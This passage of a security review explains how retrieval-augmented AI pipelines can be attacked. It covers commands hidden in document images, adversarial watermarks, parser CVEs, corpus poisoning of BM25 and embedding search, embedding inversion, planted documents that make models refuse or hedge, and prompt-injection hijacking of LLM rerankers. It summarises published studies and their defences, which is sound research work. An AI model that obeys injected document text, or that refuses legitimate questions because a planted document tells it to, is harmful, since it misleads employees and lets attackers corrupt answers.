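At 120 pages, however, it exposed 21 gaps. The service had apparently switched to text extraction without notifying the user. Liu and Ming suspect it did so to save money, and Li estimates that extraction is roughly a hundred times cheaper than reading page images. A company that relies on images for security would need to make sure its software never switches to extracted text.

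A document given to a model as an image can still contain instructions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, gave six models the same documents as text and as page images, with the same commands inserted. The commands were to add a marker to the answer, put the answer in a special format, or replace it with "You are attacked!". The researchers told the models in the system prompt to treat the documents as untrusted.

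For all six models, the first two commands worked less often in images. GPT-5-nano's rate of adding the marker fell from 78% to zero, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell from 94% to 47%. A company that tested only one kind of command could badly misjudge how safe its model is. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, added the marker in only 5% of image trials but replaced its whole answer in 78%.

Using images gave even less protection when the attacker could make repeated attempts. When the attacker could try eight versions of the command to add a marker, the difference between text and images for Qwen shrank from 37 percentage points to 3. Trying eight versions also largely closed Gemini's gap for the first two commands, but GPT-5-nano remained much safer with images.

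Poor legibility can't fully explain why images help, because Gemini could transcribe more than 90% of the marker and format commands but followed only 38% and 58% of them, respectively. Legibility did matter for Qwen. Larger type and higher resolution each raised the success rate of answer replacement by more than 25 percentage points, so sharper scans could make attacks easier. On questions that required two separate passages, Qwen's accuracy with images was only 62% of its accuracy with text. Most of the other models lost little or no accuracy.

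Attackers can also change pixels so that a model misreads a page that people can still read. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across document pages and adjusted the brightness of pixels inside the letters. They then asked each model questions that it had answered correctly without a watermark. Qwen2.5-VL failed on 97% of them and InternVL2.5 on 72%, compared with 4% and 9% with an ordinary watermark. Fifteen volunteers judged all the original text readable in about 98% of their ratings of the altered pages.

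Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, a model that converts pages to structured text. The attack mainly disrupted the model's first stage, which locates the blocks of text. When they restored the correct layout, the model read the altered pages almost normally. So an error in locating the text can ruin the output even if the model can recognise every letter.

The watermark attack requires access to the model's internal values, which an attacker has if the company uses a model with public weights. Watermarks made for Qwen barely worked on InternVL, and vice versa. Shrinking the pages to at most 1,280 pixels on a side cut the success rate on Qwen from 98% to 17%, although a watermark designed for several sizes reached 33%. These rates count any wrong or missing answer as a success. A supplier could use such a watermark to stop the mailbox from reading an invoice, but inserting a chosen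 account number is harder.

Other attacks aim to make a model give an answer the attacker has chosen. *Counterfeit Answers* (Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does this by altering document images for questions known in advance. An attacker could easily predict a question such as "Which bank account does this supplier use?" The paper also cites earlier attacks in which an image becomes harmful only after software resizes it, so resizing isn't a dependable defence. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on DeepSeek-OCR that used only the text it returned. In pilot experiments, the attacks made the model repeat text, cut text short and reveal its prompt.

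An ordinary dishonest supplier would probably still find page images harder to attack. The supplier can change a stored value with a spreadsheet program, but most pixel attacks require repeated optimisation against a particular model. The exception is a plain written instruction, which needs no special skill in either format.

### Rebuilding the visible document with Prism

Li's defence, Prism, keeps the text route but changes how the text is produced. Office's file specification determines most of what a person sees, including which rows are hidden and how a number format works. Prism applies these rules directly to the file. For a document f, it computes the visible text C(f) as

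C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

The first step, atoms, collects the pieces of content, such as cells and runs of text. The next step removes what the default view hides, and then the display step applies the formatting rules. The last two steps put the pieces in order and join them into text. For the supplier's spreadsheet, the display step turns the stored 1,000,000 into 1,000 before the generator receives it. This part of Prism is deterministic and cannot follow an instruction in the file.

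The specification leaves some things undefined, such as the reading order of text boxes on a slide. In these cases Prism renders the page with two separate programs, LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look, and has a vision-language model transcribe both images. If the transcriptions agree, Prism uses them. Otherwise it marks the passage as ambiguous.

Prism corrected all five of Li's attacks. Li also generated 28 new files with variations of the four attacks that Prism's deterministic part handles. Three models gave the attacker's answer in all 84 trials with ordinary extraction and in none with Prism. A version of Prism that checks another extractor's output raised five false alarms on 193 harmless documents. The deterministic part takes about half a millisecond per document, but rendering takes about 12 seconds, and nearly every presentation has to be rendered.

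Li designed both the attacks and the defence, so a test by someone trying to break Prism would be more informative. Prism's deterministic part doesn't cover text in Excel charts or the content of PowerPoint slides, and it let through text in a half-point font, which is too small for a person to read. The vision-language model brings back some of the risks of reading images, and visible text might influence the order in which it transcribes a page. Prism also keeps everything a person can see, including visible prompt injections.

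Prism doesn't handle PDFs, and extending it to them would be difficult. Excel has exact rules for turning a stored number into a displayed one, but a PDF font can draw any shape for any character code, so software would have to recognize the shape to determine which digit the approver sees.

### Flaws in the code that opens files

The Office and PDF attacks above all rely on software working roughly as its programmers intended, but a hostile file can also exploit a bug in the software that opens it. *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, December 2025) reports a critical flaw in Apache Tika, the extractor that displayed $1,000 correctly in Li's test, so accurate extraction does not guarantee secure code.

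An attacker could trigger the Tika flaw with a PDF containing a crafted form in XFA, an XML-based format. An XML document can contain references that a parser replaces with the contents of an outside file or web address. A parser that follows such references in an untrusted document may read private files or contact internal servers. SecurityWeek lists data leaks, forged server requests, denial of service and possibly remote code execution as typical results of this kind of flaw. A supplier would only have to email the PDF to a mailbox whose attachments were processed by a vulnerable version of Tika.

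The fix was also easy to get wrong. An August 2025 advisory identified Tika's PDF module as the affected part. *CVE-2025-66516 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, later expanded the list of affected parts because the faulty code was in Tika's core library. A company that had updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable.

Giving a model page images instead of extracted text would avoid flaws in the text extractor but add image decoders, which have flaws of their own. vLLM, a popular program for running language models on a server, had two flaws that an attacker could combine. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an invalid image made vLLM return an error message containing a memory address. Computers normally randomise these addresses so attackers cannot predict them, and the leak cut the number of possible addresses from four billion to about eight. The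 attacker could then use a buffer overflow in a JPEG2000 image decoder to run code on the server.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes the attack as a malicious video link sent to a server running a video model, and notes that a default installation of vLLM has no authentication. This attack would probably not work through a mailbox that accepts only still pages. Neither the vLLM flaw nor the Tika flaw depends on how a model responds to a document, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped. A parser that can read only the current invoice and has no network access gives an attacker far less access than one that runs alongside the supplier records.

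## How can an attacker steer retrieval, and is keyword search safer than embeddings?

When an employee asks a question, the retriever scores stored passages, including those from suppliers' invoices, and puts the highest-scoring ones in the generator's prompt. An attacker who sends invoices can't change the question or the scoring rule, but can choose words that score well. The difficulty of this kind of corpus poisoning depends on the scoring rule and on what the attacker knows.

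### How each kind of search scores a passage

Dense retrieval compares the question's embedding, u, with a passage's embedding, v. Most systems use either the dot product or cosine similarity:

dot(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ

cos(u, v) = dot(u, v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

An embedding v can be pictured as an arrow of length ‖v‖. The cosine depends only on the directions of the two arrows, while the dot product also grows with their lengths.

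BM25 adds up a score for each word t in the question:

BM25(q, d) = Σₜ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L) ]

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − nₜ + 0.5) / (nₜ + 0.5) )

- f(t, d) is the number of times the word appears in passage d.
- |d| is the passage's length in words, and L is the average length.
- N is the number of passages, and nₜ is the number that contain the word. The inverse document frequency, IDF, therefore gives rare words more weight.
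- k₁ limits the reward for repeating a word, and b controls how strongly the formula favours short passages. Common values are 1.2 and 0.75.

Suppose an employee asks, "Which bank account does the toner supplier use?" The search drops common words and keeps "bank", "account", "toner" and "supplier". In a collection of 1,000 passages, these appear in 100, 150, 20 and 200 passages, so their IDFs are 2.3, 1.9, 3.9 and 1.6. The genuine record has average length and contains the first three words once each, but it gives the supplier's name instead of the word "supplier". It scores 2.3 + 1.9 + 3.9 = 8.1. An attacker sends an invoice that repeats the question and adds a false account number. The invoice contains all four words once, so their IDFs add up to 9.7. Because it is half the average length, this sum is multiplied by 2.2 / 1.75, which gives a score of 12.2.

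Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Let the question's embedding be (1, 0).

| Passage | Embedding | Cosine | Dot product | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine record | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.1 |
| Copied question with a false account number | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 12.2 |
| Nonsense text with a long embedding | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0 |

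The copied question ranks above the genuine record under all three rules. The nonsense text does so only under the dot product, because its embedding has a large norm. It scores zero under BM25 because it contains none of the question's words.

### Reaching the generator and changing the answer

A high score is not enough for the attacker. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, describe a retrieval condition and a generation condition. In the notation used earlier for RAG, a poisoned document p must satisfy both:

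p ∈ R(q, D ∪ {p})

F(q, R(q, D ∪ {p}), P) gives the attacker's answer

*ShieldRAG* (2026) uses the same pair of conditions and counts an attack as successful when the response supports the attacker's answer instead of the correct one.

The best-known early attack, PoisonedRAG, handles the conditions separately by writing each document in two parts, one that matches the question and one that supports the false answer. If the attacker has no access to the retriever, the matching part can be the question itself. PoisonedRAG plants five documents for each question, and *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) reports that its success rate on standard question sets was about 90%.

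Thornton also tested the generation condition alone by placing poisoned documents directly in the prompt beside five ordinary ones. Across 15 scenarios, the share of answers containing usable harmful instructions ranged from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4. The choice of generator therefore matters, but none of the five models reliably ignored the poisoned documents. Some systems rerank or screen search results before passing them to the model, which can add another obstacle for an attacker.

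### Poisoning retrievers built on large language models

Attackers with a copy of the encoder can use its gradient, which indicates how changing the input would change the embedding. HotFlip uses the gradient to swap tokens in a document one at a time, bringing the document's embedding closer to those of the target questions. Early work used this method against encoders that were small by current standards.

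Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, repeated the attack on newer retrievers, most of them built on large language models. They added 10 or 50 documents to collections of millions, each document 50 tokens long and optimised for a group of similar questions. They asked different questions from the same source and counted how often at least one planted document appeared in the top 20. The attacker had full (white-box) access to each model.

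| Retriever | Natural Questions, 10 / 50 documents | MS MARCO, 10 / 50 documents | HotpotQA, 10 / 50 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (older encoder) | 79% / 95% | 49% / 89% | 94% / 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 (older encoder) | 6% / 21% | 1% / 6% | 23% / 55% |
| Linq | 5% / 15% | 0% / 1% | 16% / 44% |
| Qwen3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 0.3% | 1% / 11% |
| GTE | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Contriever does so badly partly because it uses the dot product, which lets the attack succeed by making embeddings longer, as in the nonsense row of the example. The best newer models were much harder to poison. Size seemed to help within the Qwen3 family. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate with 50 documents fell from 25% for the smallest model to 11% for the largest. GTE resisted completely, but its training details are not public, so nobody outside its developers can say why. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues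 tried adding two of GTE's suspected advantages to a small Qwen3 model, but neither consistently made that model more stable.

Low success rates can also mean that the attacker stopped too early. In a small test on the Multilingual E5 encoder, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that HotFlip succeeded 16% of the time after 30 rounds of changes and 90% after 100. They targeted known questions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

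When Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues planted the 50 documents made for one retriever in another's collection, the success rate was below 1% for every pair of models, even when the target was Contriever. This suggests that an attacker who doesn't know which encoder the mailbox uses would gain little from HotFlip. An attacker could instead train a copy of the target encoder and optimise documents against that, but the study did not test this.

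Natural-sounding text seems to transfer between encoders much better. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite an irrelevant document so that it ranked highly for a question, while penalising it for copying the question's words. They trained it against Contriever, but its documents reached the results for 70–95% of questions across four encoders. HotFlip documents usually read as a jumble of word fragments in several languages, so a filter for improbable text can often catch them. Such a filter rated the rewritten documents as more probable than ordinary ones.

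### Does adding keyword search block the attack?

BM25 has no gradient for an attacker to follow, and for this reason Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues left it out of their attack tests. Thornton instead tested whether BM25 could protect an encoder when a system used both. The hybrid search scaled each score to between 0 and 1 and combined them:

score = α × vector score + (1 − α) × BM25 score

Each attack used a pair of documents on a computer security topic. One looked harmless and contained phrases linking it to the other, which held the harmful instructions. An attack counted as retrieved only if both documents ranked in the top five. In a collection of 67,941 posts from a security question-and-answer site, vector search alone retrieved 19 of 50 attacks (38%). Hybrid search retrieved none, whether BM25 contributed 30%, 50% or 70% of the score.

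This defence depended on the attacker ignoring BM25. When Thornton optimised documents for both scores, both documents reached the results in all 25 trials at every weighting. The paper reports success rates of only 20–44% because it counted an attack as successful only if the documents also appeared for fewer than 30% of harmless questions. An attacker trying to change a bank account number may not care whether the invoice also appears when staff ask about delivery dates.

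The combined attack was easier because Thornton ran it on a sample of 2,000 posts, where fewer genuine passages competed. But the defence also failed against ordinary gradient attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles. Both documents reached the results in all 25 trials, with or without BM25. A collection with few articles about security probably offers little competition for any document on the subject. Thornton also counts these attacks as failures, again because they lacked stealth.

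In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (November 2026), Sung, Zhou and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about BM25. They planted five documents for each of 623 questions about science and medicine. Each document contained the exact question followed by an injected instruction, so the attack needed no optimisation. They measured how often a planted document reached the top ten, and used nDCG, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how close the relevant documents were to the top.

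| Collection | Search | Poison in top ten | nDCG before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BM25 | 100% | 0.66 → 0.26 |
| SciFact | BGE-small, an encoder | 100% | 0.71 → 0.27 |
| NFCorpus | BM25 | 88% | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| NFCorpus | BGE-small, an encoder | 99% | 0.35 → 0.21 |

BM25 was highly vulnerable, and the encoder was no safer. Combining BM25 with an older method of computing vectors didn't help either, as at least one planted document still reached the top ten for 100% of SciFact questions and 91% of NFCorpus questions. Genuine evidence often remained in the results alongside the planted documents. With BM25 on SciFact, 74% of questions still had a relevant document in the top ten, compared with 80% before the attack. Sung and colleagues did not test whether the generator would then rely on the genuine or the planted documents.

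### How the attacker's knowledge explains the conflict

Both studies gave the attacker a target question. Thornton's gradient attack used the question only to adjust the embedding, whereas Sung and colleagues copied its words. BM25 blocks an attacker who knows the encoder but doesn't account for the keyword search. It offers little protection once the attacker can guess the question's wording. Thornton's combined attack fits this explanation, because its documents contained all of the question's keywords.

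Thornton's test of added keywords fits less well. All 25 variations failed, even with keywords making up as much as 15% of the text. Length may be part of the reason, because BM25 favours short passages and Thornton's documents were 300–350 tokens long. Thornton also needed two documents to rank highly, while Sung and colleagues needed only one of five to appear.

An attacker doesn't need to know the whole question. On 162 longer SciFact questions, Sung and colleagues gave the attacker two randomly chosen words from each, about a fifth of the useful words. A planted document still reached the combined search's top ten for 39.5% of questions, and for 89.5% when the attacker had four words.

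*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) notes that existing attacks on vector databases require prior knowledge of either the users' questions or the embedding model. For the invoice mailbox, the questions are much easier to learn, because a supplier can guess that someone will eventually ask about its bank account, and that question has only about four useful words. The supplier would have to identify the embedding model by other means.

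Some studies report that BM25 resists poisoning for reasons that have little to do with security. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite genuine passages to include false facts or faulty reasoning. Against BM25, the attack success rate was zero when 5–20% of the collection was poisoned and 1.1% when 30% was. An attack succeeded only if the false passage outranked the genuine one and misled the generator, and the rewrites gained little advantage in a keyword search because they kept most of the original keywords. BM25 also found the right passage in its top five for only 7% of questions when 10% of the collection was poisoned, so Kumar and colleagues don't consider it a usable alternative.

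Keyword search is safer than embeddings against nonsense text built for a particular encoder, and probably against documents that match a question's meaning without using its words. It is no safer against an invoice that copies a predictable question, an attack that takes less effort against most companies. BM25 makes the result easier to investigate, since an operator can see exactly which words gave an invoice its score.

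### Defences and their effect on search quality

To defend against copied questions, Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects documents containing nearly all of the question's words, with rare words weighted more heavily. But a document that contains all the words in a question is often the one the employee wants.

Pathmanathan and colleagues developed two defences that work on the embeddings:

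- **RAGPart** cuts each document into fragments and embeds them separately. It averages the embeddings of different groups of fragments, runs a search with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often. A poisoned fragment therefore has less influence on the document's position. With five fragments in groups of three, each document needs ten averaged embeddings.
- **RAGMask** starts with more documents than it needs and hides short stretches of each one in turn. If hiding a stretch sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question, it removes the stretch and scores the document again.

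RAGuard's main defence works after retrieval. For each question, the generator first answers with all k passages and then answers k more times, leaving out a different passage each time. The defence gives passage i a suspicion score:

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without that passage, and ΔHᵢ is how much the generator's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. The weight λ was 0.5 in the experiments. The system discards the passage with the highest score before giving its final answer.

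| Defence and test | Attack success before and after | Search quality before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap filter, SciFact | 100% → 0% | nDCG 0.47 → 0.44 |
| Overlap filter, NFCorpus | 91% → 0% | nDCG 0.27 → 0.13 |
| RAGPart, Multilingual E5 | 73% → 0% | Found a relevant document: 94% → 76% |
| RAGMask, Multilingual E5 | 73% → 9% | Found a relevant document: 94% → 80% |
| RAGuard's filter, ordinary encoder | 10% → 0% | Right passage in top five: 26% → 26% |

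In the tests of the overlap filter, RAGPart and RAGMask, the attacks copied the question and counted as successful if a poisoned document reached the results. In the RAGuard tests, an attack counted as successful if a false passage outranked the genuine one and misled the generator. The search quality figures compare performance on clean collections, except for RAGuard, where 10% of the collection was poisoned.

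The overlap filter did well partly because Sung and colleagues set it to catch the attack they were using, rejecting documents that contained at least 95% of the question's weighted words. When the attacker copied only four words, poisoned documents still got through for 78% of SciFact questions. Lowering the threshold to 40% reduced this to 5% but also cut nDCG on clean data to 0.08. A separate method that favours varied results did not change the attacker's success.

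The defences proposed by Pathmanathan and colleagues cause large losses in search quality, although the paper says they preserve it. Across four encoders and two collections, the share of questions for which the search found a relevant document fell by 16–37 percentage points with RAGPart in groups of three, and by 9–20 points with RAGMask. The RAGMask quality and security results also come from different configurations, since the quality test hid one token at a time and the security test hid ten.

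Both defences also depend on the attacker having added something to an irrelevant document to make it rank highly. Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that the defences may fail if the false document is naturally about the question, as with a page that places Mount Everest in Spain. Similarly, an invoice with a false bank account number is relevant to a question about the supplier's account, and no one can tell from its similarity score that the number is wrong.

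RAGuard's filter could in principle catch that invoice because it measures how a passage changes the answer, but the attacks in its tests were weak, succeeding only 3–10% of the time without a defence. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter can miss two poisoned passages that support each other, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. An attacker could exploit this by sending the invoice twice with small changes. The filter can also remove a genuine passage if it is the only one containing the answer, as may well be the case for a supplier's bank record.

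With five passages, the filter needs six generator calls per question. RAGuard's other layer trains the encoder to rank false rewrites below the originals and adds no generator calls. At 10% poisoning, this training reduced attack success only from 10.1% to 7.2%, and at 5% the trained encoder did worse than the ordinary one.

### Recovering text from stored embeddings

An attacker may want to read other companies' invoices instead of changing answers about them. Text can sometimes be recovered from its embeddings. In 2023, a system called vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts in its best setting. It is therefore a mistake for a company to store embeddings with less care than the text, even though they look like meaningless numbers.

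The method, known as embedding inversion, uses two models. The first guesses the text from its embedding. The second embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and revises the text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted one such system, vec2text, to two commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60–80 characters, with up to five revisions. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization and any leading or trailing spaces. It recovered 24.5% of general prompts, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. The rates for Mistral's encoder were lower, at 31.6% for health prompts and 18.5% for general ones.

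The health texts were short requests, many with predictable openings such as a question about symptoms, so these figures don't mean that a thief could recover 47% of medical records. Elaasar and Lopes also didn't measure recovery of names or numbers. A bank account number is probably harder to reconstruct than a common phrase, since the model can't guess the digits from context. But their search was limited, and a more persistent attacker might recover more.

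The attacker needs the stored embeddings, the name of the encoder and the ability to run it on new text. Training the two models for OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two newer attacks that need less preparation. ALGEN uses a small number of leaked examples to learn how to translate the victim's embeddings into those of the attacker's own encoder. Zero2Text needs no prior training. A language model generates sentences, and the attacker tests them by querying the victim's encoder. All the inversion attacks compared in that paper require either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) mentions another attack designed for cases where the attacker can't query the target encoder directly.

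A company can make inversion harder by adding random noise to its embeddings, but the noise also distorts the meaning that the search relies on. Another proposal is to multiply every embedding by a secret number, which changes its length but not the direction that carries its meaning. According to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), this has no practical effect because the attacker can rescale each embedding to length 1.

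A keyword index is no safer if stolen, because it records which words appear in which passages, and a thief can read account numbers from it directly. Most RAG systems also keep the original passages, because the generator needs them. Inversion matters most when the embeddings are stored separately, for example by an outside provider, or when a company deletes the text but keeps the embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings the same kind of access and deletion rules as the text they came from.

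### Documents that stop the system answering

An attacker can also plant a document that makes the generator refuse a legitimate question. In early versions of this attack, the document contained an odd string of characters found by trial and error, or told the model to refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, found that these methods were less effective on newer models. One of them, MutedRAG, got its documents into the top five results for 94% of Natural Questions queries but made GPT-5.2 refuse only 6%.

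The paper's own attack, TabooRAG, surrounds the subject of the question with an invented legal or safety problem, so that answering appears to break a rule the model already follows. It gives the model no instruction. In the mailbox, the planted document might claim that a court order prohibits disclosure of the toner supplier's bank details. The attacker uses a language model to revise the document on a separate RAG system until it ranks highly and causes a refusal, then plants it in the target system without testing it there.

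With one document per question, TabooRAG made GPT-5.2 refuse or fail to answer 76% of Natural Questions queries, 69% of MS MARCO queries and 95% of HotpotQA queries. These figures exclude questions the model couldn't answer before the attack. Across nine models and the three question sets, TabooRAG's success rate averaged 62% even after Meta's PromptGuard screened new documents for injected instructions. The strongest competing attack in each test averaged 37%.

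The attack transfers because different developers train their models to refuse similar things. Documents developed against Llama-3-8B, a small older model, worked 83% of the time on GPT-5.2. Invented details such as file names and dates also mattered. When Li, Wang and colleagues removed these details and screened the documents for plausibility, success on GPT-5.2 fell from 75% to 11%.

An employee who gets an open refusal at least knows that something is wrong. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called DEJA that makes answers vague and uncertain instead. It repeatedly changes a document and keeps the versions that still rank highly but make the answer less useful. An employee who gets a vague answer about a bank account may assume that the records are incomplete.

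Adding BM25 keyword search to vector search made TabooRAG more effective. On Natural Questions, it raised the share of planted documents reaching the top five from 82% to 95%, and GPT-5.2's refusal rate from 76% to 84%. TabooRAG documents begin by paraphrasing the question and then repeat its key terms, so they score well in both searches.

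## Do rerankers and screening models help or hinder an attacker?

A reranker or a screening model can remove an invoice that ranks high in the first search before it reaches the generator. But either model has to read the invoice first, which gives whoever wrote it a chance to influence the result.

### How a language model ranks passages

A company can turn a general-purpose language model into a reranker by giving it the question, some passages and an instruction to judge relevance. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (2026) describes four ways to do this:

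- **Pointwise:** The model judges each passage separately, for example by answering "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" becomes the score.
- **Pairwise:** The model sees two passages and picks the more relevant one. Comparing every pair among k passages takes k(k − 1)/2 calls, which is 45 for ten passages.
- **Listwise:** The model sees the whole list and writes out a new order, often in a single call.
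- **Setwise:** The model picks the best passage from a small set, and ordinary sorting code builds a ranking from repeated picks.

In pointwise ranking, a hostile invoice can change only its own score. In the other methods, it shares a prompt with competing documents, so its text can also affect how the model treats them. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the model's confusion of data with instructions and its tendency to follow a passage that conflicts with its instructions.

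Qian and colleagues built two attacks that exploit these weaknesses. Objective hijacking replaces the task, so that the model looks for a marker in the attacker's passage instead of judging relevance. Criteria hijacking keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the marked passage counts as the best match. Only objective hijacking requires the attacker to know something about the ranking method.

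### Which models and methods were most vulnerable

Yin, Wang and colleagues repeated these attacks on more models in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (February 2026). They ran up to 4,096 trials for each combination of model, method and attack. In each trial, the model ranked two or four web passages. The researchers then injected text into a passage the model hadn't put first and ran the ranking again. The attack succeeded if that passage now came first.

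| Model | Pairwise: objective / criteria | Setwise: objective / criteria | Listwise: criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% / 3% | 73% / 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% / 8% | 87% / 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% / 95% | 90% / 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% / 71% | 95% / 91% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4% / 3% | 6% / 5% | No valid output |

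Pairwise and setwise ranking were the most vulnerable overall. Listwise ranking did better on average, but it gave the larger models almost no protection against criteria hijacking. Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, perhaps because they follow instructions better regardless of who wrote them. But objective hijacking also succeeded against the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, in 99.9% of pairwise trials.

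Flan-T5, an older Google family, had average attack success rates of about 3% in pairwise and setwise ranking, far lower than the other models. It is an encoder-decoder model, which reads its whole input in both directions before writing anything, while the others process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues think this design explains the resistance, but they tested only one such family, so its training could be the reason instead.

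The attacks also made search results worse. BM25 supplied 100 passages per question, and the models reranked them setwise. Across 15 models, the attacks cut the average nDCG of the top ten results from 0.658 to 0.295. BM25 alone scored 0.506, and most of the attacked rerankers scored lower than that. Flan-T5-XL barely changed under attack, and its normal score of 0.695 was fairly close to the 0.746 of the best model in the test.

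Injected text did more harm at the end of a passage than at the beginning for 14 of the 15 models. In the separate trials with pairs, its position usually made little difference. Attacks also tended to work better on collections of short texts, probably because the injected text made up more of each passage. Invoices are often short, so the mailbox may be more vulnerable to these attacks.

The fall to 0.295 is a worst case, because Yin and colleagues injected text into every candidate that human judges had marked irrelevant. They acknowledge that a real attacker would rarely control all of those candidates. A toner supplier controls only its own invoices, so the trials with one altered passage are closer to its situation. But those trials gave the passage directly to the reranker, and the search might never have retrieved it.

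### Seven attacks through a whole pipeline

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), by the same team, follows attacks through every stage of the pipeline. It studies Amazon product search, where a seller edits a product's description so that a shopping assistant will recommend it.

Yin and colleagues tested a pipeline in which a retriever, either BM25 or the encoder BGE, supplied ten products and Qwen3-8B reranked them listwise. The same model then acted as the generator, receiving the top five and recommending three. For each of 200 queries per retriever, they attacked the product that the system normally ranked tenth and, in a separate run, the one it ranked sixth. Neither would normally have reached the generator.

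The seven attacks were of three kinds. One used criteria hijacking, adding the same command to every description. Three (CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP) had a language model write and revise persuasive text for each product. The other three (SRP, RAF and STS) used gradients to choose tokens, as HotFlip does against encoders.

The table gives the results for products normally ranked tenth, averaged over the two retrievers. For the last column, the researchers placed the altered product in a fixed list of search results, so the attack could not affect retrieval.

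| Attack | Retrieved | Among the generator's five | Recommended | Recommended with fixed search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command | 59% | 21% | 15% | 44% |
| CORE-review | 92% | 61% | 47% | 55% |
| CORE-reason | 95% | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| TAP | 88% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| SRP (gradient) | 77% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| RAF (gradient) | 77% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| STS (gradient) | 71% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

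Retrieval filtered out about a fifth of the attacked products, but only 11.5% of those normally ranked sixth. It hurt the fixed command most, because the command diluted the product description with words unrelated to the query, while the persuasive texts stayed on topic. CORE-reason repeated the query, which improved its position in the search. As a result, it did better in the full pipeline than when the search results were fixed.

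Yin and colleagues held the search results fixed to isolate the reranker's effect. Adding a reranker while still giving the generator all ten products raised attack success by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Cutting the list to the top five then lowered it by 4.6 points, leaving the attacker with a net gain of about 12 points. Reranking helped the fixed command and the persuasive texts most, raising their success by 25.5 points on average, compared with 4.5 for the gradient-based attacks. TAP was an exception because it often moved its product up but not into the top five. Cutting the list lowered its success by 17 points, to below its level with no reranker.

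Part of the explanation may be that the reranker and the generator are easiest to influence at different positions in the list. Yin and colleagues moved the same attacked products from sixth to tenth place in the input, leaving the other eight products unchanged. For one group of products carrying the fixed command, this raised the share that the reranker put in its top three from 49% to 84%. When the generator received the list directly, the same move lowered the share it recommended from 27% to 22%. The other attacks showed the same pattern, though the effects on the gradient-based ones were small. A weak match enters the reranker near the end of the list, where hostile text affects the reranker most. If the reranker promotes the product, the generator receives it near the start, where the generator is more likely to recommend it.

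### Why testing the generator alone misleads

Earlier studies of these attacks put the altered document straight into the generator's prompt. In a full pipeline, the chance of success is a product of three terms:

P(recommended) = P(retrieved) × P(in the five, if retrieved) × P(recommended, if in the five)

For the fixed command, this gives 0.593 × 0.346 × 0.720 = 0.148, and for CORE-reason, 0.948 × 0.712 × 0.793 = 0.535. The last terms are similar, so nearly all the difference between the two attacks comes from the stages before the generator. The last terms are also not far above chance, because the generator recommends three of its five products and picking at random would give 60%.

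A company that tests only its generator may also prepare for the wrong attack, because attacks can rank differently in the full pipeline. When Yin and colleagues gave the generator all ten products directly, with the attacked one last, TAP succeeded 78% of the time and CORE-reason 31%. In the full pipeline, TAP fell to 40% and CORE-reason rose to 54%.

The gradient-based attacks ended at 2% or less on average for products normally ranked tenth. Yin and colleagues report this as below 2% and describe it as a collapse before the generator. But in their own figures, these attacks reached only 1–2% even with fixed search results, so retrieval can't account for much of the failure.

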